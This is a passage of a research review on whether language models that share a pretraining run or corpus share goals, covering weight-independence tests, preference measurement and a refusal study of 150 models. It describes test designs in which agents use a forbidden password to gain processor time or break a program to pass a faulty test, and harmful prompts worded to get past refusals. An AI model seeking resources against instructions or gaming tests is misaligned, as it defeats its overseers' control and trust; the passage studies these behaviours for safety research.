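When early checkpoints are missing, the finished weights can still show whether two models started from the same network. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) develops statistical tests of the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights.

The tests use the fact that the order of a network's hidden units, the intermediate elements of a layer, is arbitrary. Reordering them together with their connections doesn't change the network's output. Fine-tuning does not normally reorder them, so unit 12 in a base model still corresponds to unit 12 in its descendants. Networks with separate random starts have no such correspondence between units with the same number.

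For each layer, the test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using each unit once. If unit *i* pairs with unit *π*(*i*), and the layer has *h* units, the rank correlation between the two orders is:

*r* = 1 − 6 × Σ(*i* − *π*(*i*))² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, the sum is zero and *r* is 1. If the pairing is random, *r* will be close to 0. The test converts *r* into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

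Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture, which form 210 pairs. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 pairs with a common ancestor. One of these models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. Three tests comparing Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.98.

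Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did. Researchers therefore cannot prove whether two models share ancestry by comparing their predictions.

Sharing a training corpus does not make two models fail the independence tests. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter networks on the same corpus with different initial weights and data orders. They ran four tests at each of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual among that many.

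Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat the simplest tests by reordering the hidden units. The researchers' more robust test uses the fact that many networks have two sets of weights leading into each hidden unit. Anyone who reorders one set must reorder the other in the same way, so the test matches the two models' hidden units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also works when the models have different architectures, and it can identify which parts they share. For example, it showed which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one. The test's output isn't mathematically guaranteed to be a valid p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs.

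In all these tests, "independent" refers only to the initial weights. Two models count as independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. The data-seed models in PolyPythias count as dependent because they started from the same weights, although each was pretrained separately in full. The tests can therefore detect when two models thought to share only training data also share initial weights, but they cannot rule out other connections between two models.

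### Hidden sharing

Two models can also share early training, as when a researcher saves money by copying a partly trained network and giving each copy the remaining text in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models made this way disagree less the later they branch. Same-corpus pairs made this way would look too much like siblings, so the estimated run effect would be too small.

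Overlapping text mainly affects pairs of models trained on different corpora. Many corpora, including at least three of the main sources in DataDecide, draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some of DataDecide's corpora are also variants of one another. Three mix the same two sources in different proportions, and others leave out a single component, such as Reddit posts or computer code. The corpus effect depends on how different the corpora are, so the researcher should also report results for the least similar ones.

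Corpora can also share a filter. In DataDecide, a classifier that favours educational pages helped select text for several corpora. Another filter was trained on an early version of Tülu 3, a post-training dataset. Chang and colleagues later post-trained their models on Tülu 3, so one of their 25 corpora probably contained text chosen to resemble the post-training examples. That corpus could appear to interact with post-training in general when it only fits Tülu 3 unusually well.

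Synthetic text, which is written by a language model, creates a link between models that can't be detected from their initial weights or the names of their corpora. If two developers add text from the same chatbot to their corpora, both models may acquire some of its traits. Suppose this raises the similarity of different-corpus pairs from 0.60 to 0.68 and that of same-corpus pairs from 0.75 to 0.77. The corpus effect, which is the difference between the two similarities, then falls from 0.15 to 0.09, even though the text has more influence on the models. Direct distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions, can have the same result. Removing every mention of a trait from the text may not prevent this. Tang and colleagues found that preferences can pass between separately pretrained models even through lists of numbers.

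Older corpora avoid much of this problem. The Pile dates from 2020, and C4, one of DataDecide's sources, comes from an April 2019 web crawl, so both predate ChatGPT. But they also lack what people have since written about AI assistants, and such writing is one way a corpus might influence a modern model's goals.

Data from the end of pretraining needs a separate check because a small amount may have a large effect. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in their last 1% of tokens, yet refused differently after identical post-training. Two models with mostly different corpora could therefore become more alike if their developers ended pretraining on the same high-quality dataset.

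A common tokenizer is a weaker link, but it can still make models respond similarly to unusual spellings or rare words. Unrelated developers sometimes use nearly the same one. Tang and colleagues found that the tokenizers of Pythia and a model from the chip company AMD agree on their first 50,277 entries. The design already requires the same tokenizer for every run, so all the models share its influence. The researcher can test whether this matters by rewording the test items and checking whether the similarities stay about the same.

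Apart from the tokenizer, outsiders can look for these links only if the developer publishes the corpus. PolyPythias and DataDecide provide their pretraining text, so a researcher can search it for duplicated documents, chatbot output and examples from the post-training data. Companies rarely release the text behind their own models, even when they release the weights. Two such models may pass every test of weight independence even if they learned from the same teacher model.

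## Measuring goals so that the comparison is fair

Once researchers have models of known ancestry, they need a way to compare the models' goals. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. A stated preference is the one a model reports when asked a general question, and a revealed preference is the one its choices show in concrete situations. Tests of stated preferences take few resources and work on small models, but the stronger tests require models that can carry out tasks.

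### Questionnaires

The simplest way to measure a model's goals is to ask the model about them. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes prompts for a model to rate activities from 0 to 100. In one wording, the model rates how much it would personally enjoy the activity, and in another, it is told to imagine a free day.

Opinion polls written for people provide ready-made questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used poll questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. If a model gives the first group's answer on *n*₁ questions and the second group's on *n*₂, its agreement score is:

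agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Their main models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they also trained some with 1 to 3 billion. The base models first needed fine-tuning to reply with an option number. After training on a mixture of the two groups' opinions, models that answered directly exaggerated the majority view, while models that reasoned first stayed close to the mixture's proportions. All models in a comparison should therefore answer in the same way.

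A researcher can also test a base model before any post-training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured the probability a model gives each of 82 nouns as a one-word answer to a question. Some nouns concern individual achievement and others relationships. Half of the questions asked about the best thing, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and half about the worst. A model that ranks "success" high as the best thing and low as the worst has a preference of some kind, but a model that ranks it high both times may do so only because the word is common. The method worked on pretrained models with 2 and 3 billion parameters and could probably work on smaller ones, since it requires only word probabilities.

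Asking models about their preferences can make unrelated models look more alike than they are. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examined which sources 13 models favour when two sources give conflicting facts, and then asked the models which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 cases, a model's answer and its behaviour significantly favoured opposite sides. Agreement between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 in their behaviour and 0.77 in their answers. If questions about goals have the same effect, a questionnaire will hide some of the differences that come from ancestry.

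### Utilities fitted to many choices

A single answer reveals little about how strongly a model prefers something. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 and asked them to choose one from each pair. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain each model's choices.

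Their method uses a Thurstone model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the predicted probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

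The Bradley–Terry model is a simpler alternative with one number *b* per option. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, added a term *α* for a model's habit of choosing whichever option comes first. When *x* comes first, the probability of choosing it is:

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*ₓ − *b*ᵧ + *α*))

Several models in their study had a large *α*. Sibling models may inherit the same habit of picking the first option whenever they are unsure. If every model sees the options in the same order, siblings with this habit will appear to share preferences. Presenting each pair of options in both orders prevents this.

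The fitted numbers are of little use unless the choices are coherent. One check is to count cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in under 1% of triples for the largest models, and more in weaker ones. Another check is to predict choices left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) predicted 94.4% of such choices correctly on average, and were about as accurate for their smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, as for the rest. A model with one billion parameters may pass these checks on simple choices, but the researcher has to confirm this for each set of items.

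Comparing every pair of scenarios takes many queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes a test with 144 scenarios, which form 10,296 pairs. Ten repetitions of each pair took 102,960 queries for one model, so a study of 150 models would need over 15 million. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the number of queries by selecting the most informative pair at each step. Each model then answers a different set of questions, so researchers who use this method should compare fitted utilities rather than raw choices.

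### Whether stated preferences predict actions

A model's utilities could be coherent and still not influence what it does. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models and four writing tasks, including essays and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the incentive had no detectable effect.

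The tasks and judges were sensitive enough to detect other changes. When the prompt urged the model to try hard, its work won 76.8% of comparisons. Work that would benefit a harmful cause won 40.5% against work with no cause attached. The models could adjust how well they wrote, and did so when the cause was plainly harmful, but their own rankings did not affect the quality of their work.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that how well a model's preferences predict its behavior depends on the action. They measured how five leading models ranked 72 entities to which a user might donate. Two ways of measuring the rankings agreed closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). The rankings also predicted which entities the models would recommend for donations (0.94 to 0.98) and, less strongly, how often they refused to recommend one (0.57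 to 0.83).

But the rankings hardly predicted performance. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended the other way and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on tasks that required tools such as a web search or a command line, but they tested only ten entities and could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* reports that models' persistence in an agentic task did depend on who would receive the resulting donation. The two results are compatible, since a model can try for longer without succeeding more often.

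Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training a model to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect its work, or the preferences may be associations that the model learned from text and that never guided its actions. The first explanation is more worrying because suppressed preferences could reappear in situations where helpfulness gives no clear direction.

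Stated preferences can also be a poor guide when models do act on some preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers on standard preference tests with choices in strategic games. The test answers implied much more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than the game choices did. So neither a large run effect on a questionnaire nor a run effect of zero is enough to establish whether a shared network gives agents shared goals.

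### Choices with consequences

Wang and colleagues required models to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two work assignments from different industries and then started on it. The researchers stopped it after 300 tokens to save money, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose. The 20 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. Their rankings of question types had a median correlation of about 0.79, while their rankings of industries correlated at about 0.5 to 0.6. The lower agreement on industries fits the idea that models differ more in their actions than in their statements. However, the models also had to answer the questions they picked, so both experiments measured actions, and the two used different categories.

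Even a choice with consequences depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated the two in medical diagnosis. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a disease, asked separately for a decision, and estimated how the model weighed a missed disease against a false alarm. Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 0.2 and can't defer the decision. Diagnosing the disease makes sense only if missing it is more than 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. For a model that puts the probability at 0.5, missing the disease only has to be worse than a false alarm. Whether the two models make the same diagnosis therefore doesn't, by itself, show whether they have the same priorities. All the models in the study had difficulty describing the priorities that their own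 decisions implied.

The same problem would affect a comparison of agents. A model trained on one corpus may leave a restricted file alone because it expects someone to notice, while a model trained on another corpus expects no one to. The researcher should ask each model about such expectations in a separate conversation and compare models with similar expectations.

A stronger test sets an instruction against an incentive. For example, an agent is told to clean a dataset within a fixed allowance of processor time, but it has access to a password that unlocks more. In one version the allowance is too small to finish the job, and in another it is ample. An agent that uses the password only in the first version probably wants to finish the job. If it also uses the password when the allowance is ample, a goal of gaining resources becomes more plausible. The researcher can vary how clearly the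 instruction forbids using the password and record how often the agent uses it in each version.

Such a test needs a model that can complete the task when there is no conflict. Otherwise an agent that leaves the password unused may have failed to find it. Slama and colleagues used leading models for their tool-based tasks, even though many of these tasks took fewer than five steps. Models with one billion parameters would probably fail too often for their choices to be good evidence of their goals, so most of the public suites with repeated pretraining runs have models too small for this kind of test.

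### Situations where goals come apart

The strongest evidence comes from situations where two goals that earned the same reward in training call for different actions. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards an agent for fixing software, and every repair that passes the tests also satisfies the user. The agent could have learned to pass tests or to satisfy users. The researcher then gives the agent a task in which one test contains an error, so the program the user wants would fail it. An agent that breaks the program to pass the test behaves as if its goal were to pass tests.

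The researcher has to check that both goals earned the same reward throughout training, because even a few examples in which the rewards differed could have taught the agent which goal to follow. The agent must also be able to recognise when the goals conflict and carry out either action. To rule out confusion, the researcher can ask a separate copy of the agent to identify the faulty test, or instruct it to follow each goal in turn.

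One such situation is not enough, since the agent's choice could depend on an irrelevant detail. With a set of 50 or 100 situations, covering different programs and different kinds of error, the researcher can compare each agent's pattern of choices with those of its sibling and of a model from a second run. In principle the method works for models of any size, since a small network can learn a simple task with two possible goals. But testing the goals of a language-model agent this way requires a model that can learn the agent's work.

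### Correcting for sampling noise

In any test, each score comes from a limited number of answers. If a model takes an action with probability 0.5, it might take it 8 times in one set of 20 attempts and 12 times in the next. Because of this noise, even two identical models will not have perfectly correlated profiles.

The first step is to estimate each profile's reliability, the correlation that the researcher would expect between two complete measurements of the same model. Chang and colleagues did this in their refusal study by dividing each model's 20 answers per prompt into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and correlating the two resulting profiles. This correlation, *h*, describes a test with only 10 answers per prompt. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of the full test:

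reliability = 2*h* / (1 + *h*)

If the halves correlate at 0.74, the reliability is 1.48 / 1.74, or about 0.85. Spearman's correction then divides the observed correlation *r* between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, *ρ*ₐ and *ρ*ᵦ:

corrected *r* = *r* / √(*ρ*ₐ × *ρ*ᵦ)

With *r* = 0.70 and both reliabilities at 0.85, the corrected correlation is 0.70 / 0.85, or about 0.82.

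The correction matters most when some models are noisier than others. Suppose the true correlation is 0.80 in each of two groups of model pairs, but reliability is 0.90 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. The observed correlations would be 0.72 and 0.56. If the first group were same-corpus pairs and the second were different-corpus pairs, the researcher would find a corpus effect of 0.16 that does not exist.

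When reliability is low, the corrected figure becomes unstable and can exceed 1, so collecting more answers is better than relying on a large correction. By the general Spearman–Brown formula, if a test has reliability *ρ*, the reliability with *m* times as many answers is *mρ* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Raising reliability from 0.85 to 0.95 takes about 3.4 times as many answers, or 67 per item instead of 20.

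Repeating one prompt measures only sampling noise. A model might consistently give one answer to one wording and the opposite answer to another. If the two halves use different wordings, the reliability also reflects this sensitivity to wording.

### Removing agreement that any two models would show

The correlation between any two models' scores partly reflects items on which almost all models score alike. For example, nearly all agents will accept extra processor time if the user offers it, and few will steal a password to get it. To remove this shared agreement, the researcher subtracts each item's average score across many other models from the two models' scores on that item.

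The next table shows invented scores for six situations. Each score is the share of attempts in which an agent acquires extra processor time. The figure in brackets is the score minus the average.

| Situation | Average of other models | Sibling 1 | Sibling 2 | Model from a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 (+0.1) | 1.0 (+0.1) | 1.0 (+0.1) |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 (−0.1) | 0.7 (−0.1) | 0.9 (+0.1) |
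| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 (+0.1) | 0.7 (+0.1) | 0.5 (−0.1) |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 (−0.1) | 0.3 (−0.1) | 0.3 (−0.1) |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 (+0.1) | 0.2 (0) | 0.2 (0) |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.0 (−0.1) | 0.1 (0) | 0.1 (0) |

The original scores of the two siblings correlate at 0.98, and those of sibling 1 and the model from the second run correlate at 0.93, so all three models look almost the same. Subtracting the average lowers these correlations to 0.82 and 0. The siblings depart from the average in similar ways, while the third model's departures are unrelated to sibling 1's.

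The average should come from models outside the pair that are not siblings of either model. Including the pair artificially lowers the correlation. For example, with only four unrelated models in the average, the remainders of any two of them would correlate at about −0.33.

Subtraction also makes noise a larger share of the remaining variation. Suppose that 60% of the variation in a model's scores is common to all models, 25% is particular to that model and 15% is noise. Reliability is 0.85 before the subtraction and about 0.63 (0.25 / 0.40) after it. The researcher therefore has to estimate reliability again from the remainders before applying Spearman's correction.

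In the refusal study, Chang and colleagues used a stricter correction. They estimated template strength and request difficulty separately for each model and subtracted both, which also removes any special weakness to one template that two siblings share. A study of agents could do the same by pairing every kind of resource with every kind of rule against taking it.

Neither method shows that the shared part is unimportant. If every model in a study seeks extra processor time in the same situations, subtraction removes the goal a safety researcher would most want to know about, so the study should report the original correlations next to the adjusted ones.

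### Level and profile

Correlating two models' profiles misses differences in the level of a trait, which is how often each model shows it over all items. Comparing averages captures the level but misses differences in which items each model shows the trait on. For example, two models could both have an agreement score of 0.5 on the poll questions used by Liu and colleagues, even if one sides with Democrats on economic questions and Republicans on social ones and the other does the reverse.

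If goals behave like the refusals that Chang and colleagues studied, the corpus will affect the level much more than the profile. Text about power-seeking AI systems might make all models trained on it more inclined to take resources, while chance differences between pretraining runs determine the situations in which each model does so. A researcher who compared only profiles would then wrongly conclude that the text was harmless.

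To study the level, the researcher averages each model's scores and estimates how much of the variation in these averages comes from the corpus, the pretraining run and the post-training seed. This requires many models, because each one contributes only one average. Profiles, the patterns of scores across situations, become uninformative when the level is extreme. A model that never takes extra resources has the same score in every situation, so it has no pattern to correlate with another model's.

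Fitted utilities have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every outcome's utility leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so the utilities show only which outcomes a model prefers to others. Researchers can include an outcome such as "nothing changes" as a reference point and count how many outcomes each model ranks above it.

### Wording and judging errors

The answers a test allows can change its result as much as the choice of models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in response to general questions with how they ranked them through their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models had to choose a side in both tests, the two rankings of one large Llama model correlated at about 0.2. When that model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its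 firmer preferences were left in the ranking. When these answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, which now chose a side too rarely for their rankings to mean much.

A study of ancestry should fix the answer options in advance and count a neutral answer as a result. Rewording the items is also useful, both to check for the influence of a shared tokenizer and to see whether the run effect depends on phrasing. If the effect appears with only one phrasing, sibling models may share a reaction to that phrasing rather than a goal.

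Free-form answers also need a judge, usually another language model, and its mistakes can make siblings look more similar than they are. Siblings often write nearly identical answers, so if the judge misreads one, it will probably misread the other in the same way, and the shared error counts as agreement. Spearman's correction does not remove this error, because the judge repeats it in both halves of the answers.

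Chang and colleagues checked for this by having two authors separately label 1,200 answers from four models, without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which model had written each answer. The two then settled their disagreements. The difference between siblings and same-corpus pairs was 0.156 with the authors' labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The judge's labels may overstate the difference somewhat, but the 95% interval for the authors' figure, 0.036 to 0.294, is too wide to be sure. For agents, a researcher can often avoid the problem by recording actions that a program can verify, such as changing a test file or using a password.

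## Refusal in siblings and in models that share only a corpus

The refusal study by Chang and colleagues, an October 2026 preprint, has the fullest results on run and corpus effects. It measures which harmful requests a model refuses, which is much easier to score than an agent's goals.

### How the study worked

The researchers post-trained each of the 75 one-billion-parameter base models trained on DataDecide's 25 corpora twice, using the same procedure both times. Each run consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 866,138 examples, then preference optimization on 378,301 pairs of answers. The fine-tuning data included 110,800 safety examples, which teach the model what to refuse and what to answer. The researchers followed a published procedure but left out its reinforcement-learning stages, which add no safety data. The 150 finished models form 75 pairs of siblings, 300 same-corpus pairs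 and 10,800 different-corpus pairs.

The main test has 3,212 prompts, each containing a harmful request worded to get past a refusal. The researchers removed prompts that overlapped heavily with the post-training data, since a model might have memorised the responses to them. The study collected 20 answers per model for each prompt, or about 9.6 million in total. A classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's score is its share of non-refusals, excluding incoherent answers. The correlations in this section are corrected for sampling noise unless stated otherwise.

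### The main results

The researchers also studied one corpus, labeled the main corpus in the table, in more detail. They post-trained its base models with four seeds instead of two, repeated the experiment at smaller sizes and tried a second safety dataset.

| Models | Siblings | Same-corpus pairs | Different-corpus pairs | Run effect | Corpus effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 corpora, 1 billion parameters | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 | 0.173 | 0.032 |
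| Main corpus, 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | – | 0.171 | – |
| Main corpus, 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | – | 0.211 | – |
| Main corpus, 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | – | 0.204 | – |
| Main corpus, 1 billion, second safety dataset | 0.966 | 0.788 | – | 0.178 | – |

Siblings failed to refuse almost exactly the same prompts. Over all 25 corpora, the run effect (95% interval 0.167 to 0.179) was more than five times the corpus effect (95% interval 0.024 to 0.043). Siblings were more alike than same-corpus pairs in every corpus. The least similar siblings correlated at 0.966, compared with 0.857 for the most similar same-corpus pair. By contrast, the correlations of same-corpus and different-corpus pairs overlapped widely.

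Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues recorded a prediction that the corpus effect would be at least as large as the run effect. The result contradicted this prediction, so they are unlikely to have chosen the analysis to favour the run.

A model's scores are distinctive enough to identify the run it came from. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the closest match among the siblings of all 75. The match came from the right run every time. Identifying the corpus was harder. When they compared models from an unseen run with the average scores for each corpus, they found the right corpus for 24 of 50 models, while guessing would find it for two.

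The pattern also holds for harmful requests in plain language, where the run effect was 0.100 and the corpus effect 0.029. On harmless prompts, some of which look harmful enough to trigger a refusal, the run effect was 0.120 and the corpus effect 0.023.

The results for smaller models are harder to interpret. The researchers had predicted that the run effect would shrink steadily as models grew. It was larger at 150 and 300 million parameters than at one billion, but they could not tell whether it differed between the two smaller sizes. Smaller models also refused much less often, which left less variation between prompts and may have lowered the correlation between runs. When the researchers counted harmful answers instead of non-refusals, the run effect was smaller at 150 million parameters (0.064) than at one billion (0.165). These results are a weak basis for predicting the run effect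 in a model a hundred times larger.

The classifier often labels refusals as answers. It put the average non-refusal rate at 0.528, but a correction based on human labels lowered the rate to 0.278. If the classifier makes the same mistakes across siblings, it could inflate the run effect. When the researchers checked this with their own labels, the difference between siblings and same-corpus pairs was 0.156 using the human labels and 0.047 larger using the classifier's. The interval for that excess is −0.060 to 0.157, so the classifier may have added nothing, or about as much as the human-labeled difference itself. The check is therefore better evidence that a run effect exists than of its exact size. With a different classifier, the run effect over all 25 corpora was 0.145 and the corpus effect was 0.026.

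### Repeating a run from its own seed

Siblings share a pretraining seed as well as a trained network, so the run effect could in principle come from the seed. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the main corpus's base models twice more from its original seed. They gave the original and the two new models the same post-training, each under four post-training seeds.

If the seed were responsible, models from different runs with the same seed would be about as similar as siblings. Their mean correlation was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 of same-corpus pairs than to the 0.985 of siblings. Repeating the seed therefore reproduced only about 18% of the run effect.

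Even this small gain from sharing a seed may be luck, since there were so few runs. The three same-seed pairs of base models had correlations between 0.839 and 0.851, while the three ordinary pairs ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. On harmless prompts, the same-seed models were less alike than ordinary same-corpus pairs, at 0.819 compared with 0.851.

The seed's influence on the weights fades during training. In a separate test, two runs from the same seed on the same machine differed after one training step by a few millionths of the size of the weights, and by about 2% at step 100. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the full repeat runs were about 85% as far from the original as runs with different seeds are from each other. By the end, they were about 94% as far.

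Earlier studies of other neural networks found similar instability. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) shows that small changes to a network's initial weights lead to large changes in its final weights. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained image classifiers repeatedly. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.027 with different seeds, and fixing the seed only reduced it to 0.02.

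Different hardware can add to the problem. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), networks trained on different types of GPU can be equally accurate and still make very different predictions. But in the refusal study, changing the hardware made no detectable difference. The two repeat runs used the same hardware as each other, and the correlation between them was only 0.011 higher than the correlation between the first repeat and the original run, with an interval for the difference that includes zero.

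The researchers used their two partial reruns to test initial weights and data order separately. Models that shared only their initial weights correlated at 0.822, as did models that shared only their data order, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither. Neither kind of sharing detectably raised the correlation, though a small increase could have gone unnoticed. The prompt-based intervals extend less than 0.01 either side of the estimates, but leaving out one base model at a time gave standard errors for the differences of about 0.05 for initial weights and 0.04 for data order.

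Siblings share one finished network, while the repeat runs started training identically but ended with different networks. Chang and colleagues therefore attribute the run effect to the particular trained network rather than to its seed.

### Why models that share neither a run nor a corpus are still alike

Models that share neither a trained network nor a corpus correlate at 0.779. Sharing a corpus adds 0.032 to the correlation and sharing a trained network adds 0.173, so the network matters much more than the corpus. Only about a fifth of the similarity between siblings depends on having a common network or corpus.

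The 0.779 may matter more to someone choosing a second model as a safeguard. By the classifier's labels, both siblings in a pair failed to refuse at least 90% of the time on 16.2% of the prompts. The figure was 13.2% for same-corpus pairs and 12.7% for different-corpus pairs. Adding a model from a separate run would therefore prevent only a small part of these shared failures.

In the design's statistical model, the 0.779 consists of *M*, the part of the scores common to all models, and *P*, the part that their shared post-training adds to any base model. Some of *M* is due to the difficulty of the items.

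In one subset of 1,212 prompts, where 300 requests recur across 91 templates, the researchers removed much of this by subtracting the template and request effects. The remainder depends on the particular combination of request and template.

| 1,212 prompts, all 25 corpora | Same-corpus pairs | Different-corpus pairs | Run effect | Corpus effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.210 | 0.031 |
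| After removing template and request effects | 0.421 | 0.365 | 0.525 | 0.057 |

The similarity of different-corpus pairs falls by half, so much of it came from items that are easy or hard for all models. The run effect rises from 0.210 to 0.525 because it is now measured as a share of a smaller total variation. The corpus effect also rises, but remains about a ninth of the run effect.

### Changing the safety data

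The experiment with a second safety dataset shows how much of the similarity comes from post-training. The researchers replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public sources, keeping the number of refusals of harmful requests the same. They left the other fine-tuning examples and the preference optimization unchanged. They trained the main corpus's three base models on the new mixture, using two seeds for each.

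This provides siblings and same-corpus pairs with different post-training, which fill two more rows of the original design for one corpus. The table also separates the prompts by source. The first safety dataset included training examples from the benchmark that supplied 2,000 of the prompts. The other 1,212 were built from templates.

| Kind of pair | Safety data | All prompts | 2,000 prompts | 1,212 prompts |
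|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | Both first dataset | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Siblings | Both second dataset | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Siblings | One of each | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Same-corpus pairs | Both first dataset | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same-corpus pairs | Both second dataset | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.772 |
| Same-corpus pairs | One of each | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

The run effect is almost the same within each dataset, at 0.171 and 0.178, so it was not specific to the first safety data. But siblings trained on different safety data correlate at only 0.558, well below same-corpus pairs trained on the same safety data. Changing about an eighth of the fine-tuning examples altered the pattern of refusals more than changing the pretraining run did.

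Chang and colleagues predicted that siblings with different safety data would correlate above 0.811, the average for same-corpus pairs. When the prediction failed, they limited their conclusion to models with the same post-training. Any summary of the study that says refusal depends mainly on the pretraining run needs the same restriction.

The run effect also shrinks when the safety data differ, to 0.558 − 0.470 = 0.088, about half its usual size. Under the statistical model, about half of the run effect is therefore *R*, a disposition that a base model retains with either dataset. The other half is *RP*, a base model's particular response to one dataset. This division is approximate because the two procedures still shared most of their fine-tuning data and all of their preference data. With completely different post-training, *R* might be smaller.

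Changing the safety data lowers the correlation for same-corpus pairs from about 0.80 to 0.47, so shared safety data account for roughly 0.33 of it. Because the corpus effect is so small, most of the remaining 0.47 must come from whatever else all the models share. The safety data account for most of the similarity between runs on the 2,000 prompts similar to the first dataset's training examples, but for only about 0.09 on the other 1,212.

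A model's scores still identify its run after the safety data changes, but barely. The researchers had added three base models from each of two related corpora, and all 12 models trained on the second dataset matched their own run most closely using all the prompts. With 50 random prompts, models matched their own run 14% of the time, compared with 98% when the safety data stayed the same.

Architecture, size and amount of training may explain another part of the similarity. The study's one-billion-parameter models have all three in common, so comparing them cannot show how much these factors matter. OLMo 2 1B, a separately pretrained model from the research institute Ai2, provides indirect evidence. It went through almost the same post-training as the study's models, and most of its pretraining text comes from the main corpus. If sharing text and post-training were enough, its correlation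 with the main corpus's models should be close to the correlation among those models across runs, which is about 0.81. The average was 0.671. For the main corpus's smaller models, the correlation with OLMo 2 was 0.438 at 300 million parameters and 0.318 at 150 million. Size or ability therefore seems to matter, although the smaller models' low refusal rates may account for some of the decline.

### How often models refuse

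To study the overall rate of refusal, Chang and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the prompts in the main test and corrected these averages for the classifier's errors. They then divided the variation among the 150 models into three parts.

| Source of variation in the average rate | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a corpus | 32% | 16% to 59% |
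| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The corpus has the largest estimated share of the variation here, though it had little effect on the profiles, but the intervals are so wide that the run could matter more. The estimates also depend on how the responses are labeled. With the second classifier, the corpus accounts for 23% of the variation and the run for 49%. When the first classifier counts harmful answers instead of non-refusals, the corpus accounts for 64% and the run for 24%. On harmless prompts, the corpus accounts for 12% and the run for 72%. The corpus may be the largest influence on how often a model refuses harmful requests, but this study doesn't establish that.

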